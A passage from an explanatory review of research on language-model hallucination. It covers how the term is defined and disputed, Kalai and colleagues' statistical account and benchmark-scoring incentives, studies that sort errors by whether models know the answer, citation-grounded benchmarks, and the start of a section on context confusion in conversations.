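Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the schemes by making the choice of reference part of the definition. They start with a reference world model, W, which is a formal account of what is true for a given task. In AI research, "world model" usually means a system's internal representation of its surroundings. Here it means the standard to which that representation should conform, and it can be a document, a database, a simulator or a computer program. It has three parts:

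W = (S, H, R)

S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible interaction histories, including instructions and earlier messages, and R is a set of rules about which combinations of state and history are allowed. For the refund assistant, S might cover every possible purchase date and refund limit, H might cover the conversations a customer could have, and R might include the rule that no refund comes before its purchase.

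The definition also needs a view function, V, which selects the part of W that is available for an input x. In a summarisation task this is the whole article. A conflict policy, P, settles which source prevails when sources disagree. The truth function, T, then gives each claim c one of three values:

T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

Finally, C(y) is the set of separate claims in an output y. The output hallucinates, relative to W and P, if and only if

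T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

One of their worked examples is a summary of a company's results. According to the source article, TechCorp reported third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion, against the $2.3 billion analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, attributed the shortfall to supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the shares fell 8% in after-hours trading. In the model's summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised its strong performance despite supply chain challenges. W is the article, V makes all of it visible, and P gives it priority over any outside knowledge.

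| Claim in the summary | Evidence in the article | T |
|---|---|---|
| TechCorp reported third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion | Same figure | True |
| TechCorp exceeded analysts' expectations | Revenue was $0.2 billion below expectations | False |
| Smith praised the company's strong performance | Smith explained a shortfall | False |

The summary counts as a hallucination, since one false claim would have been enough. The last verdict is less certain than the one before it, because a chief executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company, and the article does not report that Smith withheld praise. Liu and colleagues' verdict is easier to defend because they treat the article as a complete description of events for this task. Without that rule, a strict judge might mark the claim as unknown.

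The difference matters because an unknown claim does not count as a hallucination under the new definition. In another example, Liu and colleagues mark as unknown a model's claim that Freedonia, a fictional country, has a population of two million. Maynez and colleagues would have counted an equally unsupported figure in a summary as an extrinsic hallucination. The new definition can match the older one only if its rules treat everything missing from the source as false.

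### Sherlock Holmes's address

The conflict policy has a larger effect in an example from Liu and colleagues. The prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call this a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering to disagree.

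The reply claims that Holmes is fictional and that he has no address. If the passage overrides all other knowledge, the first claim is unknown, because the passage does not settle whether Holmes is fictional. The second claim is false, because the passage gives him an address, so the reply hallucinates. If facts about the real world override the passage instead, both claims are true and the reply contains no hallucination.

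The reply "221B Baker Street" would be correct under the first policy. Under the second, it would be false if the judge reads it as a claim about where a real person lives, but true if the judge reads it as a claim about the stories.

Developers face the same choice in ordinary applications. If the shop's system prompt gives a 30-day limit and the application also retrieves an old help page with a 60-day limit, they have to decide which one prevails before anyone can label the assistant's answer.

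Under the view function, an error can count as a hallucination even if the model could not look up the answer. When a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, Liu and colleagues count that as a hallucination because the official records name Jon Fosse. The view is useful for choosing a repair. Retrieving documents enlarges the view, which helps when the missing fact is written down somewhere, but helps less when the reference is the current state of a running program.

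### Limits of the formal definition

The definition is easy to apply when the world is fully specified. In chess, for example, a program can use the position and the rules to check a model's claim that White can capture the queen in one move. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that applying the definition to most other uses still requires several decisions.

A judge must first divide the output into claims. A judge who treats "TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion" as one claim would mark the whole sentence false, while one who splits it in two would mark one claim false and the other true. The overall verdict is the same either way, but the percentage of false claims falls from 100% to 50%.

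Length also affects whether an answer counts as a hallucination, because a single false claim is enough. Even when the error rate per claim is small, an answer with more claims is more likely to contain a false one, so a developer could lower the hallucination rate just by making answers shorter.

Hedged claims are also hard to classify. Liu and colleagues do not want a judge to treat "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true". They exclude the hedged version from the definition of hallucination unless the model gives something testable, such as a 70% probability. Even then, a tester would need many such predictions, because one outcome cannot show whether 70% was right.

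No complete record of the world exists for checking answers to open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues suggest using a bounded and dated reference, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures agreement with that reference, including its mistakes. When reputable sources disagree, the choice between them can be subjective. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state which source they chose so that results can be compared, though the choice may still be wrong.

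### Ignored instructions and omissions

The TechCorp summary also left out the 8% fall in the share price. Under the formal definition, this is not a hallucination, because an omission is not a claim. Liu and colleagues also treat ignored instructions and poor planning as separate from hallucination, though other researchers define the term much more broadly.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucination into 11 types, seven of faithfulness error and four of factuality error. In the table's faithfulness examples, the shop has asked its assistant to summarise a policy in one sentence. The policy allows refunds within 30 days and requires a receipt.

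| Type in HAD | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Task type inconsistency | Translate the policy instead of summarising it |
| Task requirement inconsistency | Write three paragraphs |
| Contradiction with input content | Give a limit of 60 days |
| Baseless information | Add that refunds reach the bank in two days |
| Information omission | Leave out the receipt |
| Contradiction within output content | Give a 30-day limit, then describe day 45 as in time |
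| Structural incoherence | Repeat the same clause several times |
| Factual recall error | State that April has 31 days |
| Factual inference error | Confuse a product recall in 2019 with one in 2023 |
| Fabricated entity | Refer a customer to a consumer agency that does not exist |
| Fictional attribution | Credit a real courier company with a promise it never made |

A scheme this detailed can help someone check a reply for every kind of defect. But several of its types fit poorly with Xu and colleagues' own general definition, which requires an output to appear credible while being false or unfaithful. Three accurate paragraphs about refunds are too long, and an accurate sentence that repeats itself is clumsy, but neither would mislead a reader.

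Xu and colleagues also trained a model to detect the 11 types, using about 90,000 examples made by having GPT-4o insert errors of each type into correct outputs. On 2,248 test examples, half of them correct, the detector recognised whether an output contained a hallucination 89% of the time and chose the right label 83% of the time. But it did badly on two types of plain factual mistake, which many people would regard as central cases of hallucination. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of real cases it found, was 36 out of 100 for factual recall errors and 27 for factual inference errors. It often labelled these outputs as free of hallucination, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of background knowledge.

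Like Gao and colleagues' definition for code, this one covers so many types of hallucination that a total is hard to act on. If a shop learns that 8% of its assistant's replies contain hallucinations in this sense, the problem could be long-winded replies or invented refund rules.

### Should only confident errors count?

Other researchers want to narrow the term. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident incorrect answer, meaning one that does not explicitly express uncertainty. If the correct period is not 60 days, "Refunds are available for 60 days" would count as a hallucination, but "I'm not sure, but it may be 60 days" would not.

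They give two reasons. Older definitions often required the error to sound plausible, but nearly everything a modern model writes sounds plausible, so the requirement now excludes almost nothing. They also regard confident errors as more dangerous, because nothing in the wording prompts the reader to check. Kim and colleagues then divide these errors by whether rewording the question can produce the right answer.

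Their audit suggests that researchers agree with the distinction more often than they apply it. It covered text-based papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The survey was small, and authors who care about definitions may have been more likely to reply.

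Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reach a similar definition from a practical problem. If a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and that confidence is accurate, 60 of the answers are right. If every error is a hallucination, the model can avoid all 40 only by withholding all 100 answers, including the 60 correct ones. If only confident errors count, the model can give every answer with a suitable warning. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis.

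A crude version of this definition would let a developer eliminate hallucinations by attaching "I may be mistaken" to every answer, without correcting any errors. Yona and colleagues anticipate this and require the hedge to match the model's internal uncertainty about that answer. If a model expresses doubt, it should be likely to give a conflicting answer when asked again. This condition is stricter than Kim and colleagues' test of the wording, but checking it requires repeated sampling or access to the model's internals.

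Yona and colleagues also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a warning can cover only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code.

Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, that an agent can fail without making a false statement. If it has to submit a form but its internal picture of the page lacks the submit button, it may truthfully report that it does not know how to continue, and the form remains unsubmitted. Similarly, the shop's hedged refund answer can still mislead a customer who ignores the warning. A developer who counted only confident errors would need a second measure for failures like these.

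The narrow definition still requires choosing a reference. In the Google example, a confident "1998" is incorrect when judged against the document but correct when judged against the real world. Confidence is an additional condition that applies only after someone has decided what counts as incorrect.

### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. A language model that misstates a refund period has not seen or heard anything. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review the resulting dispute over the term in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. They cite a survey by Maleki and colleagues, who searched 14 bibliographic databases and found no consistent use of the term. They also cite a survey by Venkit and colleagues, who examined 103 publications and questioned 171 practitioners. Venkit and colleagues found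 that definitions had drifted and that researchers' definitions differed from users' experience of the problem.

A popular alternative is "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that people produce to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it in its 2024 guidance on generative AI for false content that a system states confidently. The term avoids suggesting faulty perception but still borrows from human psychology. Kim and colleagues argue that it is too specific to replace "hallucination", because it implies that the relevant knowledge is missing or inaccessible, whereas a model may get the same fact wrong in one reply and right in another, depending on the question. They use it only for errors that no tested rewording corrects, so their term covers only some of the errors that NIST's does. They also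 cite a study of researchers' preferences in which about 40% favoured "fabrication", a word that suits an invented bookshop better than a misread date.

In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater went further and proposed calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit". They used the word in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar tries to hide the truth while a bullshitter does not care what it is. As Müller and colleagues summarise the argument, "hallucination" is misleading because the model is indifferent to truth and has not misperceived anything. Pretraining gives the argument some support, because it rewards likely text whether or not the text is true.

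One reply is that post-training can reward correct answers. Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are correct. Neither point shows that a model cares about truth, but both make "indifferent" a less complete description of how it works. The label also has a practical drawback, because Frankfurt's term describes a speaker's attitude and applies to true statements as well as false ones. If everything the assistant writes is bullshit, a tester who needs to tell the correct 30-day reply from the incorrect 60-day one cannot use the word to do so.

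Müller and colleagues take the criticism seriously but point out that users have to decide what to do about confident falsehoods, whatever they are called. Liu and colleagues consider the word too entrenched to replace and would rather evaluators state what they checked. For the shop, "2% of replies contradicted the current refund policy" is more useful than a hallucination rate of 2%, and would still be if everyone agreed on a better term.

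## Why do models state falsehoods confidently, and are all hallucinations alike?

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none with any sign of doubt.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation for confident falsehoods. After pretraining, a model that fits its training text well will produce some false statements, even if the text contains none. Post-training then fails to remove them, because most tests give a guess a better expected score than "I don't know". The researchers use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, so they judge answers against real-world facts. Three of the four work at OpenAI.

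### Recognising valid statements and producing them

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's errors in producing valid statements are tied to its errors in judging whether a given statement is valid. Statisticians have studied the second kind of error for decades.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The training text follows a distribution p, which contains only valid statements. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to false statements:

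err = p̂(E)

Anyone who can read off the model's probabilities can use them to judge statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. To test the judge, an examiner draws half the statements from the training distribution and half at random from E. If err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"), then

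err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training distribution.

The proof takes only a few steps. The judge can go wrong by accepting a false statement or rejecting a valid one.

- Every false statement it accepts has a model probability above 1/|E|. The share of E that it accepts is therefore no larger than the probability that the model produces one of those statements.
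- The share of valid statements it rejects is within δ of the probability that the model produces a rejected statement. Some of these are false and count towards err. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they add no more than |V|/|E|.

Each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test, so adding the two error rates gives 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

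The two subtracted terms are often small. One is small because there are usually many more ways to get a fact wrong than right. Pretraining tends to reduce the other, δ, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability could lower its training penalty by rescaling their probabilities. If both terms are close to zero and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of the model's output is false.

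The judge may do badly for several reasons. The model may be unsuited to the task, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" across ten trials. It processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. False statements in the training text can also add errors, so the bound is conservative because it assumes perfect text. Birthdays are hard to judge mainly because no pattern can predict them.

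### Facts that appear once in training

A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training data, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong. This rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training examples, divided by the total number of examples.

Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements. Five give Ana's birthday, three give Ben's, one gives Carla's and one gives Dev's. Carla's and Dev's are singletons, so the singleton rate is two in ten, or 0.2. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. Ten examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large samples.

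If a user asks about one of these new people, the model has learned the form of an answer but not the correct date. Any date it names has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The singletons indicate how much the training text left out, but they need not be the facts the model gets wrong. It may have memorised Carla's birthday perfectly.

The formal result assumes that the right answers are random and independent, that each has only one wording, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. With N training examples, at least 99% of the time,

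err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For a perfectly calibrated model, 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.2, this gives

0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180

so at least 18% of its answers would be false. With only one million examples the guarantee falls to about 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large samples.

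### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies only to base models, which have had pretraining alone, and does not make hallucination inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be a very poor model of ordinary text, so δ would be large. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer them.

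Another objection concerns what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, as having no semantic notion of truth. In that version, a statement is a fact if the training distribution could produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version allows any division into valid and false statements, but it assumes that all training text is valid, which is not true of real text. Kalai and colleagues expect false training text to raise the error rate. That seems right if one judges errors against the world, but it does not follow if, like Bang and colleagues, one judges them against the training data.

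The theory also does not explain how a base model words its errors. A calibrated model could in principle hedge as often as its training text does. The second part of the account concerns why models so often give a specific date instead of hedging.

### Why guessing improves a test score

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining to answer scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student filling in every blank on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this all-or-nothing grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing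 a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay from a confidence of about 0.67.

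Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model answers 70 correctly with complete confidence and has a 40% chance of being right on each of the other 30. If it guesses on those 30, it will get 12 right and 18 wrong on average.

| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 82 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 74.3 | 70 |
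| 0.5 | 1 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 28 | 70 |

Under ordinary grading, the version that guesses gains 12 points and ranks higher, although it also makes 18 false statements. Guessing is still the better choice at a threshold of 0.3, because the model's confidence is 0.4, but not at thresholds above 0.4.

Hallucination researchers had already studied penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold and that the main benchmarks should adopt it, since a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh many others that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, argues that both next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

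The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but it does not show how much benchmarks shape any model's behaviour. That depends on how strongly developers train towards them and what else they reward. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its competitors on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, but also gave wrong answers more often and abstained less often. This is what we would expect if training rewarded guessing, although one comparison between companies' models cannot isolate the cause.

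Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also treats every error as equally serious and "I don't know" as the only way to express doubt, when a model could also ask a question or leave out a doubtful detail. An ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes, but that harm varies between users. A shop might accept an assistant that is 75% sure which shelf holds the scarves, but want much more certainty before the assistant promises a refund.

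A threshold helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will give that answer at every threshold in the table.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models get Kalai's birthday wrong because they lack the fact, but they also give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the correct information in its parameters and how certain it is of its wrong answer.

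| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct information present | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Correct information absent | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here refers to the model's probabilities, not its wording. A "hesitation" can therefore sound as confident as any other answer, and would then count as a confident error under Kim and colleagues' definition.

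Simhi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral) on two sets of trivia and search questions. To test a model's knowledge, they showed it three example questions and answers, then asked it each question six times. They counted six correct answers as knowledge and six wrong answers as a lack of it. They excluded questions with mixed results, which made up fewer than 6% of the total.

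They then changed the prompt around the questions that the model had always answered correctly. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated ordinary users and others included typing errors. With these prompts, the models got between 4% and 14% of the questions wrong. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

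To check the division, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They took the average activations for correct answers (F) and for hallucinated ones (H), and shifted each new activation vector E towards the correct ones:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the shift. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help mainly when the information is already there. On the trivia questions it corrected between 13% and 21% of the errors on known facts and between 5% and 7% of the others.

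The gap supports the division, though the categories are not cleanly separated. Steering failed to correct most errors on known facts, and it corrected a few where the information was supposedly absent. Six attempts with one style of prompt may also be a poor test of what a model knows. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting six out of six, if the attempts are independent. Some later errors could then be ordinary variation rather than an effect of the new prompt.

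Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The measures included the probability of the first answer token and the spread of meanings across repeated answers. The same questions produced these errors under different prompts more often than chance would predict, so the errors were not just noise.

These hallucinations are a problem for any account based only on missing facts. Kalai and colleagues' general bound can still apply to them, since it covers models that represent a task badly, but the singleton rate cannot predict them. They also make the usual safety measure, having a system decline to answer when its certainty is low, less effective. Simhi and colleagues found that methods based on certainty did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on these.

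### A test based on rewording

Kim and colleagues divide confident errors into groups without needing access to a model's internals. They only reword the question, without adding hints, a method they call re-elicitation.

They generated 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with different instructions and five decoding settings, such as temperature. In one version of the test, the three instructions asked only for an answer. The other added a fourth, "If uncertain, say: I don't know". Each question then received one label.

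| Answer to the original question | Answers to the other versions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Any | No hallucination |
| Not correct | At least one correct | Semantic illusion |
| Not correct | None correct, and the model expresses doubt at least once in the whole test | Expressed uncertainty |
| Wrong and confident | All wrong and confident | Confabulation |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

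The labels apply to questions rather than individual replies, which can produce odd results. If the model first answers "I don't know" but then answers a paraphrase correctly, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the original reply was not a confident error. If the model confidently gives a wrong answer to the original question but hedges on one paraphrase, the question counts as expressed uncertainty.

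A model that knows nothing about a question can also get the label "semantic illusion" through a lucky guess. If it picks at random among five plausible answers, it has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, which is enough for the label. In the experiment, one model answered only about 17% of the paraphrases correctly for the typical semantic illusion, and the other about 13%. These rates are well above chance for a question about a date or a name, but they do not suggest that the models could easily recall the answer.

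Kim and colleagues recognise that the labels depend on how many paraphrases they try. An extra paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30.

### Which errors the existing methods correct

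The main experiment tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on trivia from TriviaQA and short factual questions from SimpleQA. The models answered without documents or search. Kim and colleagues then applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some change the model's computation while it writes, some examine the finished answer, and others supply outside information. The methods received only the original questions, with no paraphrases or labels.

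When the instructions asked only for an answer, confabulations made up 36% of the questions the models got wrong, semantic illusions 62% and expressed uncertainty 2%. When the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

Most of the confabulations had therefore turned into admissions of doubt, not correct answers. This can still be a large improvement for a user, and it requires only one sentence in the prompt. The result also supports Kalai and colleagues' view that a model may state a guess as fact partly because the situation calls for an answer. But a single hedge in any version changes the label, so the figures do not show that the models would admit doubt every time a user asked.

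Correcting the errors was harder. With answer-only instructions, the seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected an average of 3.9% of the confabulations they detected, compared with 29.5% of the semantic illusions. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, but they too corrected a larger share of semantic illusions.

Detection followed a different pattern, with uncertainty-based methods missing about a third of both kinds of hallucination under answer-only instructions. These methods missed half of the confabulations that remained after the models were invited to express doubt. In these cases the model stayed confident in every version, so its wording did not reveal the error. Signals from the model's internal activations detected them better than signals from the text.

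Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as an error that rewording cannot fix, which could make the comparison circular. They reply that the gap also appears for methods that do not reword anything. This is a good answer, but the gap could also appear simply because semantic illusions are easier questions, on which almost any method does better.

The division does meet IBM's old standard of pointing to a repair. If the shop's assistant gives the wrong refund period but gets it right when a tester rephrases the question, the developer can start by revising the prompt. If no wording works, the assistant probably needs the policy document. Kim and colleagues recommend trying paraphrases before adding a search system, because paraphrasing takes fewer resources.

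It is uncertain how far these results extend, because all the models in both studies are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Simhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues tested whether the labels were stable in a few other models, but not how well the 14 methods worked on them. Larger models may know more of the answers and recognise more of the gaps in their knowledge, which could change the share of each kind of error.

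Answers are also easiest to compare when the questions are short and have one correct answer. A 500-word reply may contain 20 claims, and paraphrasing the question may produce 20 different ones, with none that match. Neither experiment covers a model that searches the web, reads documents or answers a series of related questions.

### Real sources and unsupported claims

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer replies, using 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up, so every conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

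An automatic judge extracts individual claims, searches for each cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

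To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. They judged each programming reply as a whole and counted it as a hallucination if it contained any invented package, import or function. The averages below therefore combine a percentage of claims with a percentage of replies.

| Model | Average hallucination rate without web search | With web search |
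|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped much more with finding real sources than with reporting them correctly, as the results for research questions show. A claim can fail both checks, so the percentages may overlap.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
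| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited a missing or incorrect source in about one claim in 16, but the source failed to support the claim about half the time. A reader who clicks the link and finds a real paper therefore still doesn't know whether it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that papers' titles are common on the web, while their detailed findings often appear only in the full text. The models also could not open PDF files from their search results, though the judge could.

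These percentages measure how often the models' claims lack support from a source, not how often they are false, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues also chose subjects where obscure details matter. They note that models in the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates of around 1% on easier questions about well-documented topics, even without search.

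The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten replies, its decisions matched those of human checkers 97.0% of the time on whether a source was correctly cited and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two human checkers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge is accurate enough to establish a gap as large as the one between 6.4% and 51.6%, but not to rank models a few points apart.

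In a smaller experiment in the same study, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. This may be because real papers, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training text, so a guess about them has a chance of being right. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives, but it also means that a test with only invented items could make a model look more cautious than it is.

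### How often do newer models hallucinate?

*HalluWorld* (2026) provides a few results for models newer than those in HalluHard. The benchmark checks answers against a fully specified reference world, so the judge does not have to search for the correct answer. On its 12 hardest combinations of task and format, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, both with extended reasoning. OpenAI's older o3 had a slightly lower rate, 15.5%.

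Averages like these hide large differences between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning had a rate of 50% on one of the 12 combinations and 0% on another. The researchers selected the 12 because many models did badly on them, so the averages don't estimate rates in ordinary use.

The 17% for GPT-5.5 and the 38% for GPT-5.2 come from tests with different tasks, references and units, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress. Within HalluHard, where the comparison is fair, newer and larger models from the same company generally hallucinated less. All of these models came out before summer 2026, so the figures don't reliably indicate how often the models that have since replaced them hallucinate.

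## When is an answer wrong because the model lost track of the conversation?

A customer tells the shop's assistant that she bought a scarf on 2 March, then corrects the date to 12 March. On 5 April she asks whether she can still return it. The assistant counts from 2 March, gets 34 days and refuses the return. If it had counted from 12 March, it would have got 24 days and offered her a refund.

The assistant had the right policy and did the arithmetic correctly, but it used the wrong one of the two dates in the conversation. Tests that ask a single trivia question cannot reveal this kind of error, because they contain no earlier messages for a model to lose track of.

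Context confusion means that the model lost or misused information in the conversation. The term describes the cause of an error, so a tester can't identify it from the wording of a reply alone. "You bought the scarf 34 days ago" contradicts the customer's message, so many researchers would also call it a hallucination. To get evidence about the cause, the tester has to give the same model the same facts in one clear message and compare the replies. If the model now answers correctly, the conversation probably caused the error. If it still fails, the tester has to look for another cause.

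### Six routes to a wrong answer

A model can lose track of a conversation in several ways, which need different fixes. The last column of the table gives the nearest term from Breunig's article *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*.

| Route | Example from the shop | Breunig's term |
|---|---|---|
| Information cut off or lost in a summary | The application deletes old messages to save space, including the corrected date | None |
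| Information present but overlooked | The correction is one line in the middle of a very long conversation | Distraction, in part |
| Irrelevant material used | The assistant has a tool for gift cards and uses it to answer a question about a refund | Confusion |
| Contradictory material unresolved | Both dates are in the context and the assistant uses the old one | Clash |
| An earlier error reused as fact | The assistant misreads an order number once and repeats it in every later reply | Poisoning |
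| An early guess never revised | The assistant assumes an online order and keeps applying the online rules after the customer mentions a till receipt | Clash |

Breunig's example of poisoning comes from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5, which played Pokémon as an agent. False information about the game sometimes got into the agent's goals and summaries. This could take a very long time to undo, and the agent pursued goals it could not reach. The agent also illustrates distraction, which Breunig defines as relying on a long context at the expense of what the model learned in training. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, though DeepMind's researchers called this observation anecdotal.

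Breunig uses "context confusion" only for cases where a model uses superfluous material, so the phrase covers one of the six routes. In one of the article's examples, researchers gave a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 a query and descriptions of 46 tools. The model failed, although the descriptions fitted easily into its context window, but it succeeded when they gave it only 19. The boundaries between Breunig's categories are not entirely firm, since the article discusses an experiment on early guesses under "clash" but names "Context Confusion" as the explanation.

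Breunig's scheme does not cover errors caused by deleted messages, which are the application's fault rather than the model's. Unresolved contradictions are more clearly the model's failure. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that current models sometimes treat content as still valid after the user has changed their mind, as happened with the scarf.

### Position and length

Much of the early research on long contexts looked at where in the context the information was. According to *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper *Lost in the Middle* established that models favour material at the beginning and end of a long context and neglect the middle. A developer who accepted this as a general rule would put the refund policy first or last in the prompt.

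Later tests suggest that length matters more consistently than position. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma makes software that retrieves passages for language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that very long contexts work badly, but it published the code for its experiments.

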